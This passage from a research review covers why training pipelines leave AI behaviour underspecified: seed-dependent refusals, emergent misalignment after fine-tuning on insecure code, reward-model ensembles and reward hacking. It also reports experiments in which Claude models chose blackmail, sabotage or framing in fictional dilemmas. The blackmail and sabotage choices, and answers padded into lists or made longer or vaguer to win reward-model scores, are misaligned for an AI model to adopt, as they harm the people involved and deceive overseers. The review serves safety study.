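corrected r = r / √(ρ₁ × ρ₂)

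Here r is the measured correlation, and ρ₁ and ρ₂ are the reliabilities of the two lists. A list's reliability is its expected correlation with a second list made from 20 new answers per prompt by the same model. The researchers estimated it by splitting each model's answers to each prompt into two sets of ten and correlating the two resulting lists. If that correlation is h, the reliability for all 20 answers is 2h/(1 + h). For example, h = 0.895 gives a reliability of 0.945.

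In one group of twelve models, the measured correlations were 0.930 between models from the same pretraining run and 0.767 between models from different runs. Dividing both by a typical reliability of 0.945 corrects them to 0.98 and 0.81. The correction raises both by about the same proportion, so it did not create the gap.

Mistakes by the judge are a more serious concern. The judge often counted refusals as non-refusals. It put the average non-refusal rate at 52.8%, which Chang and colleagues lowered to 27.8% using human labels. Two models from the same pretraining run give very similar answers, so the judge might make the same mistakes on both and exaggerate their agreement. To check, two of the researchers labelled 1,200 answers from four models without knowing which model had written each one. The gap in uncorrected correlation was 0.156 with the human labels and 0.203 with the judge's.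 The interval for the human figure runs from 0.036 to 0.294, so the gap is probably real but its size is uncertain.

### Repeating a run with the same seed

Chang and colleagues also pretrained one of Ai2's models twice more from its original seed. Runs from the same seed can still differ because GPUs do not always add numbers in the same order, and rounding then makes the sums slightly different. In a short test, the weights of two such runs differed by a few parts in a million after the first step. By the end of full training, each rerun was about 94% as far from the original, in weight space, as two runs with different seeds are from each other. Jordan's image classifiers had diverged in the same way after a 0.1% change in a single weight.

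After safety training, models from these three runs had an average correlation of 0.844. This is only slightly above the 0.814 for runs of the same recipe with different seeds, and far below the 0.985 for models from a single run. Chang and colleagues did two further runs, one keeping only the initial weights of an earlier run and the other keeping only its data order, and neither detectably raised the correlation. A developer who lost a model's weights therefore could not recover its pattern of refusals by retraining from the same seed.

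Ordinary tests would not have told these pretraining runs apart. The two reruns had held-out losses of 2.649 and 2.652, and Ai2's three runs averaged 2.655. These differences are smaller than the typical standard deviation between seeds across all the recipes, which was 0.0125. On a set of ten benchmarks, the reruns averaged 58.1% and 57.8%, and Ai2's runs averaged 57.9%. The pretraining pipeline therefore underspecifies which harmful requests the finished model will refuse.

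### Which prompts and how often

The data recipe mattered more for how often a model failed. It accounted for 49% of the variance in the models' average non-refusal rates, compared with 32% for the pretraining run and 19% for the order of the post-training examples. These shares are imprecise, and the interval for the data recipe runs from 12% to 70%.

The two results are compatible because correlation does not depend on the models' average rates. If one model's non-refusal rate is five points higher than another's on every prompt, their averages differ by five points but their correlation is 1. Chang and colleagues saw something similar when they checked their procedure on another Ai2 model, OLMo 2, by repeating the DPO stage with the examples in three different orders. On one set of prompts, the refusal rate ranged from 46.6% to 52.9%, but the prompt-by-prompt correlations between the first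 model and the other two were at least 0.98. A data recipe could likewise make models refuse more or less often overall, while chance in pretraining affects which prompts they refuse. The experiment does not show how either effect arises.

Chance still strongly affects the average rate. A single model's rate typically differed from its recipe's long-run average by 3.4 points, about as much as the recipes differed from one another. When Chang and colleagues compared two recipes using one model from each, they ranked them differently from the six-model averages 23% of the time. Using three pretraining runs per recipe would reduce the typical error to 2.0 points.

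All these models are small. With the most closely studied recipe, the gap between models from the same run and models from different runs was 0.204 at 150 million parameters, 0.211 at 300 million and 0.171 at 1 billion. Nothing suggests that the gap vanishes with size, but three small sizes are weak evidence about models hundreds of times larger. Replacing the safety examples with others from different public sources barely changed the gap.

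### The last text before safety training

Two models can also behave alike after supervised fine-tuning and then respond differently to the next stage of training. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) started from a single 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 checkpoint that had been trained on 49 billion tokens. They trained six copies of it, each on 500 million more tokens of a different kind of text. One copy was trained on ordinary web pages and another on safety text, which describes harmful situations, gives unsafe draft responses and then criticises or revises them. All six then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which included examples of refusals, and the same DPO on 60,000 pairs of answers.

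After supervised fine-tuning, the web and safety copies scored within about a point of each other on refusals, general ability and following instructions, and the safety copy did not score higher on any of them. After the DPO stage, which was meant to make the models more helpful, both copies refused harmful requests less often. The table shows how many percentage points their refusal rates fell on three sets of harmful requests.

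| Test | Web copy | Safety copy |
|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 11.7 | 8.4 |
| BeaverTails | 33.0 | 27.8 |
| XSTest (unsafe requests) | 51.9 | 35.7 |
| Average | 32.2 | 24.0 |

These differences came from the models' training history, not their seeds. Lu and colleagues deliberately trained the copies on different text, and when they repeated the later stages with three seeds, the average losses varied by less than a point. The tests after supervised fine-tuning did not reveal this history, but a developer with a record of each copy's training text would at least have had a reason to expect a difference. Such a record would not help with Chang and colleagues' models, because runs of the same recipe use the same text.

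The order of the training text also mattered. Lu and colleagues trained two more copies on the same safety text and the same filtered web text, in opposite orders. The copy that read the safety text last lost 2.6, 25.2 and 34.8 points on the three tests, while the copy that read it first lost 12.7, 44.2 and 50.7. The effect also appeared when the researchers replaced DPO with reinforcement learning on a simple arithmetic task. Both copies learned to solve about 59% of the problems, but the web copy's refusal rate fell by 16.9 points and the safety copy's by 6.1.

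Refusal phrases alone do not seem to explain the protection. A third copy gained no consistent protection from training on discussions of how AI systems should behave, even though these contained more explicit refusals than the safety text. The safety copy was not clearly safer overall. It also refused more harmless requests, and an automatic classifier found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were.

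The effect shrank as the extra text became a smaller part of pretraining. The web copy lost 9.1 points more than the safety copy (measured slightly differently from the table) when the 500 million tokens followed 49 billion others, but only about 0.5 points more when they followed 4 trillion. A final stage of this size would probably make little difference to a model pretrained on trillions of tokens.

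### Fine-tuning seeds and harmfulness

Fine-tuning on harmless data can also weaken refusals, by an amount that varies with the fine-tuning seed. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on two general question-and-answer datasets with all safety-related questions left out. They used five seeds for each combination of model and dataset, saved a checkpoint after each of five passes through the data, and measured the share of 440 unsafe requests that each checkpoint fulfilled.

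Fine-tuning raised this share in every case, but the size of the increase varied. In the most extreme case, the Llama model fulfilled 73% of the requests with one seed and 82% with another. Some of this range comes from randomness in the answers rather than in the training. If each answer were an independent draw, five equally harmful models would typically span about five percentage points on a test of this size. The nine-point range was also the largest of about twenty that the researchers could have highlighted.

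To test whether the data or the fine-tuning process was responsible for the increase in harmfulness, Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama model on its own answers to the training questions. Harmfulness rose far less than with the original answers. The content or style of the data therefore seems to cause most of the change, and the seed affects its size.

### Emergent misalignment

Fine-tuning on one narrow task sometimes makes a model behave badly on many unrelated ones, an effect Betley and colleagues called emergent misalignment. In their original experiment, which *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) summarises, they fine-tuned models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, on code with hidden security flaws. The models learned to write insecure code, but they also began to give toxic and harmful answers to general questions. Fine-tuning on secure code did not have this effect, nor did fine-tuning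 on insecure code presented as educational.

The fine-tuning data do not require this result. They contain only programming requests, so a model that writes insecure code but otherwise stays the same could fit them as well as one that has become malicious in general. The pipeline is underspecified only if ordinary training can produce both kinds of model.

In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice many times, varying the learning-rate schedule. They looked for runs that had learned this narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere. To measure this, they recorded the largest difference in score on other questions between any two runs where the better-scoring run also had the lower loss on the financial data.

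Most of the apparent variation between runs was noise, and the largest difference shrank as the researchers added questions. On the 24 questions that earlier studies had used, it was 16 to 17 points out of 100, which could be mistaken for evidence of two kinds of solution. On general user questions, the largest difference in harmlessness was 18.8 points with 24 questions, 8.7 with 100 and 4.1 with 200. On 320 questions about harmful topics, it was 2.1 points. Runs with a lower loss on the financial data tended to behave worse elsewhere.

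Zhang and colleagues found no strong example of a run with an equal or lower loss and clearly better behaviour. They cite earlier work by Soligo and colleagues, who found that a model learns the general solution more easily than the narrow one. If that is right, emergent misalignment resembles the networks that always learned x₁ instead of x₁ × x₂, because the data allow more than one solution but training reliably produces the same one. However, Zhang and colleagues searched with only one model and one dataset, and they varied the learning schedule rather than comparing many seeds.

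### Results from two seeds

In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) found less consistent results across a wider range of models. They fine-tuned 12 open models separately on insecure code and on secure code, with two seeds each. The models then completed 240 neutral sentence openings, and another language model scored the completions from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned. The effect of the insecure code is the average score after fine-tuning on secure code minus the average score after fine-tuning on insecure code. Seven models showed no significant effect with either seed. The table gives the results for the other five.

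| Model | Parameters | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 billion | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 1.02 | 1.21 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 billion | 1.34 (not significant) | 2.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 billion | 0.99 (not significant) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 billion | 0.34 (not significant) | 1.00 |

Schreiber and Goldstein count the last three models as inconsistent because the effect was significant with only one of the two seeds. But the effect was positive with both seeds in all three models, so the table does not show that some runs became misaligned and others did not. The size of the effect may vary between runs, as it did in Fraser and colleagues' experiment. Two seeds are too few to tell whether the effect varies continuously or clusters around two values.

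Schreiber and Goldstein tested checkpoints throughout the 40 or so training steps. In the seven runs with significant misalignment, the models had already learned 93% of the insecure-code task, on average, by the last checkpoint before it appeared. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had mastered the task by step 8 with no significant misalignment, but was badly misaligned by the end. For Qwen3-235B, the last safe checkpoint was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other, so when misalignment appeared depended partly on chance.

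This appears to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' result, because the early and late checkpoints were about equally good at the task but behaved very differently elsewhere. The two teams probably measured learning in different ways. A model's loss can keep falling after its task score has peaked, as the model becomes more confident in answers it already gets right. Zhang and colleagues compared runs by loss and found that lower loss went with worse behaviour. If the same holds for insecure code, the early and late checkpoints would differ in loss despite performing about equally well on the task.

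A test with GPT-4o fits this explanation. Schreiber and Goldstein could not see intermediate checkpoints, so they reduced the learning rate to 3% of its default. The model kept 97.7% of its performance on the task, while the misalignment effect fell from 2.38 points to 0.56.

The gap in timing was much smaller with other data. When Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 models on reckless medical advice, all 12 scored worse on the same sentence openings, and this change appeared on average after the models had learned about 39% of the task. No model could learn 90% of the task without the change. This is a less clear test of emergent misalignment, though, because many of the sentence openings concern safety and harm, as does reckless medical advice.

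### Superficial features of the data

The results can also depend on details of the data that researchers did not mean to vary. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B alternately on harmful and safe financial advice. The harmful advice made the model broadly misaligned, and about 40 examples of safe advice reversed the change. Further harmful advice then had little effect, so the model seemed to have become resistant to it.

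The safe answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar, a second round of harmful advice misaligned the model again. The apparent resistance had depended on answer length, much as the maze agents' preference for yellow did on the colour channels of their images.

Pretraining data may also influence how far misalignment spreads. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) studied this in a small artificial world where models could learn a good or a bad way of doing each task. The researchers pretrained four models with different shares of bad examples, trained them all to behave well, and then fine-tuned them to do one task badly. When that task was easy, bad behaviour spread to 15–18% of cases in other areas, regardless of the pretraining mix. When the task was hard, it spread further in models that had seen more bad examples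 in pretraining. Because the researchers trained only one model per mix, some of this trend could be due to chance, and they leave open whether it holds for real language models.

### Similar overall rates, different behaviour

Most studies of emergent misalignment report a single number, the share of answers that a judge considers misaligned. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, examined what this number leaves out. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets, which gave 104 fine-tuned models, and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour in each, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). They left out test questions on the same subject as the fine-tuning data. For each behaviour, they calculated

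Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

This is the share of the possible increase that actually occurred. A rise from 20% to 60% gives a Δ of 0.5.

The usual single rate, based on eight questions from the original study, correlated strongly with the average change across behaviours (rank correlation 0.84) but was a much poorer guide to which behaviours had changed. Among 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models with identical single rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 in Δ on at least one behaviour. The largest difference within each pair had a median of 0.28, compared with about 0.07 when the same model was measured on different samples of questions. Averaged over the eight models, fine-tuning on insecure code produced a single rate of zero but a Δ of 0.18 for discrimination.

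Deception accounted for 63% of the largest disagreements, which makes the 68% less striking. The models already gave deceptive answers to 46–70% of the relevant questions before fine-tuning, so the rate had little room to rise. At a starting rate of 60%, a rise of eight percentage points is enough for a Δ of 0.20.

Δ depended heavily on the starting model. Averaged over all behaviours and datasets, it was 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B but only 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. Domingues and colleagues suggest that their fine-tuning method, which adjusts only certain parts of the network, may have had less effect on Qwen3.8-27B because of its unusual architecture. They found no clear relationship with model size among models of 4 to 70 billion parameters. Schreiber and Goldstein found that larger models were more susceptible, but this trend came mainly from models above 200 billion parameters.

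Domingues and colleagues ran each combination of model and dataset only once, so the pairs with the same single rate differed in their starting model, their data or both. The benchmark therefore does not show how much two runs of the same fine-tuning would differ. Chang and colleagues studied refusals across several pretraining runs of the same recipe, but none of these studies induced emergent misalignment across such runs. If the pretraining run affects which harmful requests a model refuses, it may also affect which kinds of bad behaviour appear after narrow fine-tuning.

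## Ways to reduce or expose the ambiguity

The most direct way to stop a pipeline from producing models that use the wrong rule is to add training examples on which that rule fails. Designers need to know the competing rules to write these examples, but very few examples may be enough.

### Adding examples on which the rules disagree

The learner described earlier, which has seen only birds in woods and cars in cities, could go by either shape or background. More photographs of the same kind cannot change the odds between the two rules, but a designer can change them by adding photographs of birds in streets, labelled "bird". If 5% of all labels are wrong, each new label has a probability of 95% under the shape rule and 5% under the background rule, so it multiplies the odds in favour of shape by 19. A learner that began by favouring the background by 1,000 to 1 would favour shape by about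 7 to 1 after three photographs. If it began at a million to one, it would need five photographs to favour shape.

The new photographs still don't narrow the possibilities to one rule, because a third rule, which labels a photograph "car" only if it shows a car shape in a city, also fits all of them.

| Photograph | In the training data | Shape rule | Background rule | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
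| Bird in a wood | From the start | Bird | Bird | Bird |
| Car in a city | From the start | Car | Car | Car |
| Bird in a street | Added | Bird | Car | Bird |
| Car in a wood | No | Car | Bird | Bird |

A designer who had thought of only two rules would believe the ambiguity was resolved, but the model might still classify a car in a forest as a bird.

Small changes to the training data can alter how a neural network behaves. In *Learning Which Features Matter*, Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned RoBERTa models on 20 tasks that each paired a grammatical feature with a superficial one. In one task, every sentence in the first category had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", so a model could use either feature. The researchers then replaced a small share of the training sentences with ones that had only one of the two features, labelled by the grammatical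 feature.

| Pretraining text | Share of such sentences at which the grammatical rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million words | The change was incomplete even at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million words | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion words | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion words | Models often chose the grammatical rule with none |

Most of the models could already recognise the grammatical features when the training labels were unambiguous. More pretraining mainly changed which feature they preferred. The number of unambiguous examples they needed also depended on the competing feature. The models had little preference for sentence length but a strong one for capital letters. When the choice was between irregular verbs and capitalised words, the model with the most pretraining needed 10 unambiguous examples in 10,000, while those pretrained on 100 million or 1 billion words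 needed 100.

In *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020) added new sentence pairs to the MNLI training set. They made each pair by taking a sentence from MNLI and swapping its subject and object, so that "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" became "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", and labelled the second sentence as not following from the first. They added 101, 405 or 1,215 of these pairs and fine-tuned 15 copies of BERT on each version of the training set.

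Models trained with 101 added pairs averaged 53% accuracy on the subject-object swaps in HANS. With 405 added pairs, about a thousandth of the training set, they averaged 100%. Runs without the added pairs had scored from 0% to 66% on these sentences, so adding 405 pairs removed nearly all the variation between runs. Accuracy on MNLI stayed at about 84%.

The benefit spread to some other constructions. Accuracy on sentences with relative clauses rose from 33% to 83%, and with 1,215 pairs, accuracy on sentences with prepositional phrases rose from 41% to 89%. But accuracy on passives reached only 13%, and adding passive sentences to the training data helped even less. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT already represented most of the relevant grammar and needed only a small amount of added data to use it, but may not have represented passives well enough for this to work. The models also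 became less accurate on sentences where word overlap gives the right answer.

McCoy and colleagues found a real case like the car in the wood. When they added HANS-like examples to the training data, they also tried withholding some types of sentence. One version included passives paired with a false hypothesis, such as "The senators were helped by the managers" followed by "The senators helped the managers", but left out passives paired with a true one, such as "The managers helped the senators". BERT then scored 0% on passives with true hypotheses, apparently because it had learned that nothing follows from a passive sentence.

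These researchers all knew which rule they wanted to discourage. Someone who suspected that the maze agents preferred colour to shape could have added yellow gems and red lines to their training, but would probably not have thought to balance the red and green channels. Examples can help without directly contradicting the wrong rule. Qin and colleagues' centre-embedded statements changed how models formed questions, but that effect would have been hard to predict.

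### Choosing among runs by stress test

Designers who can't change the training data can train several models, run a stress test on each, and keep the best. This works only if at least one run produces a good model. For example, none of the 100 BERT runs produced a model that handled passives.

Selecting a model by its score on one stress test also improves its other behaviour only as far as that behaviour correlates with the score. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of 20 runs will typically be about 1.9 standard deviations above average on the test used to select it. If those scores correlate at 0.1 with scores on a second stress test, the chosen model's expected advantage there is only 0.19 standard deviations. Most stress tests were weakly correlated with each other for both Jordan's image classifiers and D'Amour and colleagues' BERT models, so choosing a model by one test would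 have done little to improve its scores on the others.

In *Predicting is not Understanding*, Teney and colleagues found that the model that did best on Camelyon17 images from one new hospital was typically not the best on images from another. Labels from the hospital where the model would be used made it easy to choose. Accuracy on 1% of the test images, fewer than 1,000, had a correlation of 0.9987 with accuracy on the whole set. A clinic that knows where it will use a model can therefore choose well by labeling a small sample of images from that site, but it learns little about how the model would do elsewhere.

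The winning score is also partly luck, particularly on a small test. A fair estimate of the chosen model's accuracy requires new examples that were not used to choose it.

### Training models to be different

Ordinary retraining may never produce the rule that designers want, because every run can have the same inductive bias. Some researchers therefore train a group of models together and add a penalty for being alike. Teney and colleagues minimise

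prediction loss + λ₁ × cos²(∇f₁, ∇f₂) + λ₂ × ‖P(∇f) − ∇f‖²

averaged over the training examples, the models and all pairs of models. The input gradient ∇f lists how much a model's output would change if each pixel changed slightly. If two models respond to the same pixels in the same proportions, cos² is 1, and if they respond to entirely different pixels, it is 0. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

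The second penalty is there because two models can have perpendicular gradients and still give the same answers on every real photograph, for example if they differ only in how they respond to isolated pixels, which rarely change alone in natural images. P keeps the part of the gradient along the directions in which real images vary, and the penalty discourages the rest. The researchers estimate these directions from unlabelled images, ideally including the kind the model will be used on.

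They tested the method on collages of four small pictures: a handwritten digit, a house number, a piece of clothing and a vehicle. In training, any one of the four was enough to determine the label. Each of four test sets kept one picture linked to the label and randomised the other three. The table shows the best accuracy among eight models on each test set.

| Training | Digit | House number | Clothing | Vehicle |
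|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.8% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| With the first penalty only | 99.7% | 50.4% | 51.5% | 50.2% |
| With both penalties | 96.5% | 85.1% | 61.1% | 62.1% |
| With both, then further training | 99.7% | 90.9% | 81.4% | 67.4% |
| Directly on the test set's kind of data | 99.9% | 92.4% | 80.8% | 68.6% |

Every ordinary model relied on the handwritten digit, the easiest of the four, so retraining would have produced models that agreed perfectly. In the further training, each model saw only the parts of the image it had responded to most strongly. On Camelyon17, the researchers retrained only the final layer of an existing network. The method raised the best accuracy on the test hospital from 68.4% to 82.5%, so the network had already extracted useful features that its original final layer ignored. Both sets of results assume that someone can pick the best model,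 which the researchers did using the test labels.

Lee, Yao and Finn (2022), in *Diversify and Disambiguate*, combine the search for different models with a way of choosing between them. Their method, DivDis, trains one network with several output heads, and each head acts as a separate classifier. The objective is

Σᵢ L(fᵢ) + λ₁ × Σᵢ≠ⱼ MI(fᵢ, fⱼ) + λ₂ × Σᵢ R(fᵢ)

L is the ordinary loss on labelled training data. The other two terms use unlabelled data from the new setting. MI is the mutual information between two heads' predictions, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's. R stops a head from giving nearly every input the same label.

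Rewarding disagreement would not work as well as penalising mutual information, because one head could learn to give the opposite of the other's answer on the new data while depending on the same feature. With two equally common labels, the mutual information is log 2, or 0.69, whether the heads always agree or always disagree. It is zero for a shape head and a background head if the unlabelled photographs contain equal numbers of birds in woods, birds in cities, cars in woods and cars in cities.

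To choose a head, a person labels a few of the unlabelled examples on which the heads disagree most. The experiments usually used 16 labels, though in one experiment a single label was enough. One test used a version of Waterbirds in which every waterbird in the training photographs had a water background and every landbird had a land background. The table gives accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background.

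| Method | Accuracy on the hardest group |
|---|---|
| Two ordinary models combined | 34.8% |
| The better of two ordinary models, chosen with labels | 36.0% |
| DivDis with two heads | 82.4% |

Choosing between two ordinary models hardly helped because both had learned much the same rule. On Camelyon17, DivDis reached 90.4%, compared with 86.7% for the best of five other methods that use unlabelled images. It did much worse on CelebA, a collection of face photographs, where its accuracy on the hardest group was 55.0%. A competing method reached 81.1% when the researchers could tune it using labels identifying each group, but only 40.6% without them.

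DivDis needs unlabelled data in which the misleading pattern doesn't hold. If the new photographs also showed waterbirds only on water, two accurate heads would have to agree on nearly all of them, and the objective would not separate the rules. The method can therefore reveal ambiguity in a model's behaviour only on kinds of input that someone has already collected.

### Ensembles of reward models

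Another option is to keep several models and combine their answers. If their mistakes differ, the average will be more accurate than a typical model, and disagreement between them can be a sign to users that an answer is unreliable. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Helping or Herding?* on reward models, which learn from people's choices between pairs of answers and then score new answers. Developers use these scores to train a language model or to choose the best of several answers.

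The researchers pretrained T5, an open language model from Google, five times at each of three sizes. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times on each of three tasks, giving 25 reward models per task and size. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, average accuracy on held-out human preferences was 71.4% for summaries of Reddit posts (with a standard deviation of 0.8 points across models) and 69.2% for helpful answers (0.6 points).

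These models disagreed once they were used to choose answers. When two reward models from different pretraining runs each picked the best of 16 answers, they picked different ones more than half the time on both tasks. The answer one reward model picked also scored clearly lower with reward models from other pretraining runs than with those from the same run. Reinforcement learning widened the disagreement. It moves a language model towards whatever its reward model scores highly, including answers unlike any in the preference data, so the training itself creates a distribution shift.

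Eisenstein and colleagues then built ensembles of five reward models. Some ensembles varied the pretraining seed, and others used a single pretraining run and varied only the fine-tuning seed. Preference data determine only the difference between two answers' scores, so adding any constant to all of a reward model's scores for a prompt doesn't change its loss. Because of this ambiguity, combining scores across models by taking the median or minimum would mean little, so the researchers added a small penalty that kept each pair of scores centred near zero.

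For Reddit summaries, researchers chose the best of up to 64 candidates and measured how often a larger reward model scored it higher than an ordinary summary.

| Reward used to choose the summary | Win rate |
|---|---|
| One reward model (average) | 85.3% |
| Five fine-tuning seeds | 87.3% |
| Five pretraining seeds | 90.0% |

The larger reward model was trained on the same preferences, so it might have made some of the same mistakes. But a separate language model, PaLM 2, also rated the ensembles better than single models on both tasks. In its ratings, pretraining ensembles had a clear advantage on summaries, but not on helpful answers when choosing the best of 32.

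### Why some errors survive averaging

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, give a formula that helps to explain why the pretraining seed mattered more. If J models have errors with variance σ² and an average correlation of ρ, the variance of the ensemble's error is

σ² × (1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

J/(1 + (J − 1)ρ) independent models would give the same variance. Five models with a correlation of 0.8 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent ones, and five with a correlation of 0.5 to about 1.7. Reward models from one pretraining run start with the same internal representations, so they tend to score the same answers wrongly. A new pretraining run changes those representations and lowers the correlation. Each of the five T5 runs also used a different sample of text from the same source, which may have added to the effect.

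Adding more models has limited value when they are correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, even an infinite number of models would be equivalent to only two independent ones. In a small test, Afrin and Shihab estimated that four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones.

Choosing among more answers makes an ensemble's remaining scoring errors more harmful, because a high score can come from a good answer or a large scoring error. If these errors follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the score of the highest-scoring of K answers exceeds its true quality by at most s × √(2 ln K) on average. For 16 answers, this limit is about 2.4s.

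Eisenstein and colleagues found several such mistakes that every reward model in an ensemble shared. In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both preferred and rejected answers were formatted as lists. After reinforcement learning with an ensemble, about half of the trained model's answers were. Summaries of Reddit posts became twice as long. On a third task, which rewarded factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong. The researchers suggest that all the reward models extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the preference data.

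Disagreement between the models in an ensemble does not reveal errors that they all share. If five reward models each score a list two points too high, their scores are the same as if the list were two points better and the models were right. Afrin and Shihab prove in general that scores from inside the ensemble cannot reveal a shared error. Detecting one takes outside evidence, such as a human judgement or a program that checks the answer.

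Later work has found shared errors in more varied groups of models. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that on one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had more highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4%. The vote scored lower than the best model partly because it included weaker models, but 15 models with independent errors and only 70% accuracy each would produce a correct majority about 95% of the time.

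It is less clear how developers could make reward models more independent. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compared reward models built on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. The Llama-based models favoured words about agency, such as achievement, while the Gemma-based models favoured words about communion, such as closeness to others. More preference data reduced the difference, but one pair still differed markedly after training on more than 630,000 preferences. Combining reward models built on different base models should therefore cancel some errors. But *Detecting Prefix Bias in LLM-based Reward Models* (2025) found that models with different initial biases ended up with similar ones after reward training, so the preference data can also create shared errors.

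Optimising against an ensemble can still fail if it continues for long enough. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model learned to solve mathematics problems using scores from several evaluators. Its accuracy rose at first, then fell while the scores kept rising. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if the members of an ensemble share a bias, training converges to the behaviour with the highest score under the biased average.

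Ensembles can still be worth the extra computation. In Afrin and Shihab's test on mathematics problems, using five judges instead of one raised the rate of selecting correct answers by about 2.8 percentage points. None of the more elaborate ways of combining the judges' scores clearly beat a plain average. However, the language model that wrote the answers solved only 3% of the problems, so this is weak evidence about stronger models.

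### Teaching reasons as well as examples

Safety training can also leave a model's behaviour ambiguous. If every training example shows an AI system refusing to blackmail someone, the model could learn a general principle or just a habit that applies to similar stories. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) compared ways of training Claude, Anthropic's language model, to act well in situations beyond its training examples.

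Their main test placed Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could achieve a goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The model took the harmful option in 22% of cases. The researchers generated about 10,000 similar dilemmas and trained the model on responses that avoided the harmful option. Although the training closely resembled the test, the rate fell only to 15%.

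They then generated new responses to the same kind of dilemma, with extra instructions that encouraged the model to discuss its ethical reasoning. They removed these instructions before training, so the model learned to discuss its reasoning without being told to.

| Training data | Rate of harmful choices |
|---|---|
| None added | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with good behaviour and ethical reasoning | 3% |
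| The same, with about three times as much data | About 1% |
| Advice to users facing dilemmas | About 1% |

The advice data were quite different from the test. A user described an ethical problem, and the model gave a considered answer without having to act. Only 3 million tokens of these data produced the same improvement as about 85 million tokens from the largest set of similar dilemmas.

On a separate automated audit that covered a wider range of misbehaviour, training on similar dilemmas did not reduce misalignment, while the model trained on advice had the best overall score. After training on cases like the test, a low rate of blackmail was no longer good evidence of better behaviour in general. Kutasov and colleagues report the same pattern in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on similar dilemmas. It almost never chose blackmail, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar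 situations far more often than later models did.

Reasons may help because they apply to more situations than the action does. A model that learns to predict an argument against deceiving an employer has some of what it needs to reject other kinds of deception. But the experiment doesn't fully separate the effect of the reasons from the effect of the responses' general quality. To produce the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave and why. Without this step, the rate of harmful choices was 19%.

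The researchers also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about AI systems that behave well. They suspected that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model relies on what it learned about AI characters in pretraining, including from science fiction. In one experiment, training on a large set of these documents and stories reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories were not about blackmail. In another, the benefit of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning.

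The model also improved faster on the dilemmas when the researchers varied its reinforcement-learning tasks by adding descriptions of software tools to some of them, although it never needed the tools. Variety does not always help, as Qin and colleagues found with right-branching sentences.

These experiments compare training data rather than seeds, so they don't show whether teaching reasons makes repeated runs more alike. Kutasov and colleagues worked mainly with Anthropic's small and medium-sized models and can't fully explain why some of their methods work. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with these methods, never chose the harmful option in the dilemmas, but the researchers say they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't test.

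## What tests of one model can show about prompts unlike its training data

Three unknowns limit what we can infer about other situations from Claude Opus 4.5's clean record in the dilemmas, and each needs a different kind of test. The model might have answered differently if the researchers had sampled its answers again. Another run of the same pipeline might have produced a model that behaved differently. Every run might also share a bias that these dilemmas did not bring out.

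| Source of uncertainty | How researchers can measure it |
|---|---|
| Chance in sampling an answer | Ask one model the same questions again |
| Chance in which model the pipeline returned | Retrain with new seeds and ask every model the same questions |
| Biases common to every run | Change something that all the runs share, such as the architecture, the optimizer or the data |

Variation from random sampling is the easiest kind to measure. Language models usually pick each token at random according to their predicted probabilities, so a model can give different answers to the same question. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred models, reports three runs of each model on each benchmark. Almost 90% of the results varied by less than one point. The most variable benchmark had only 100 questions, and its scores had an average standard deviation of 3.1 points.

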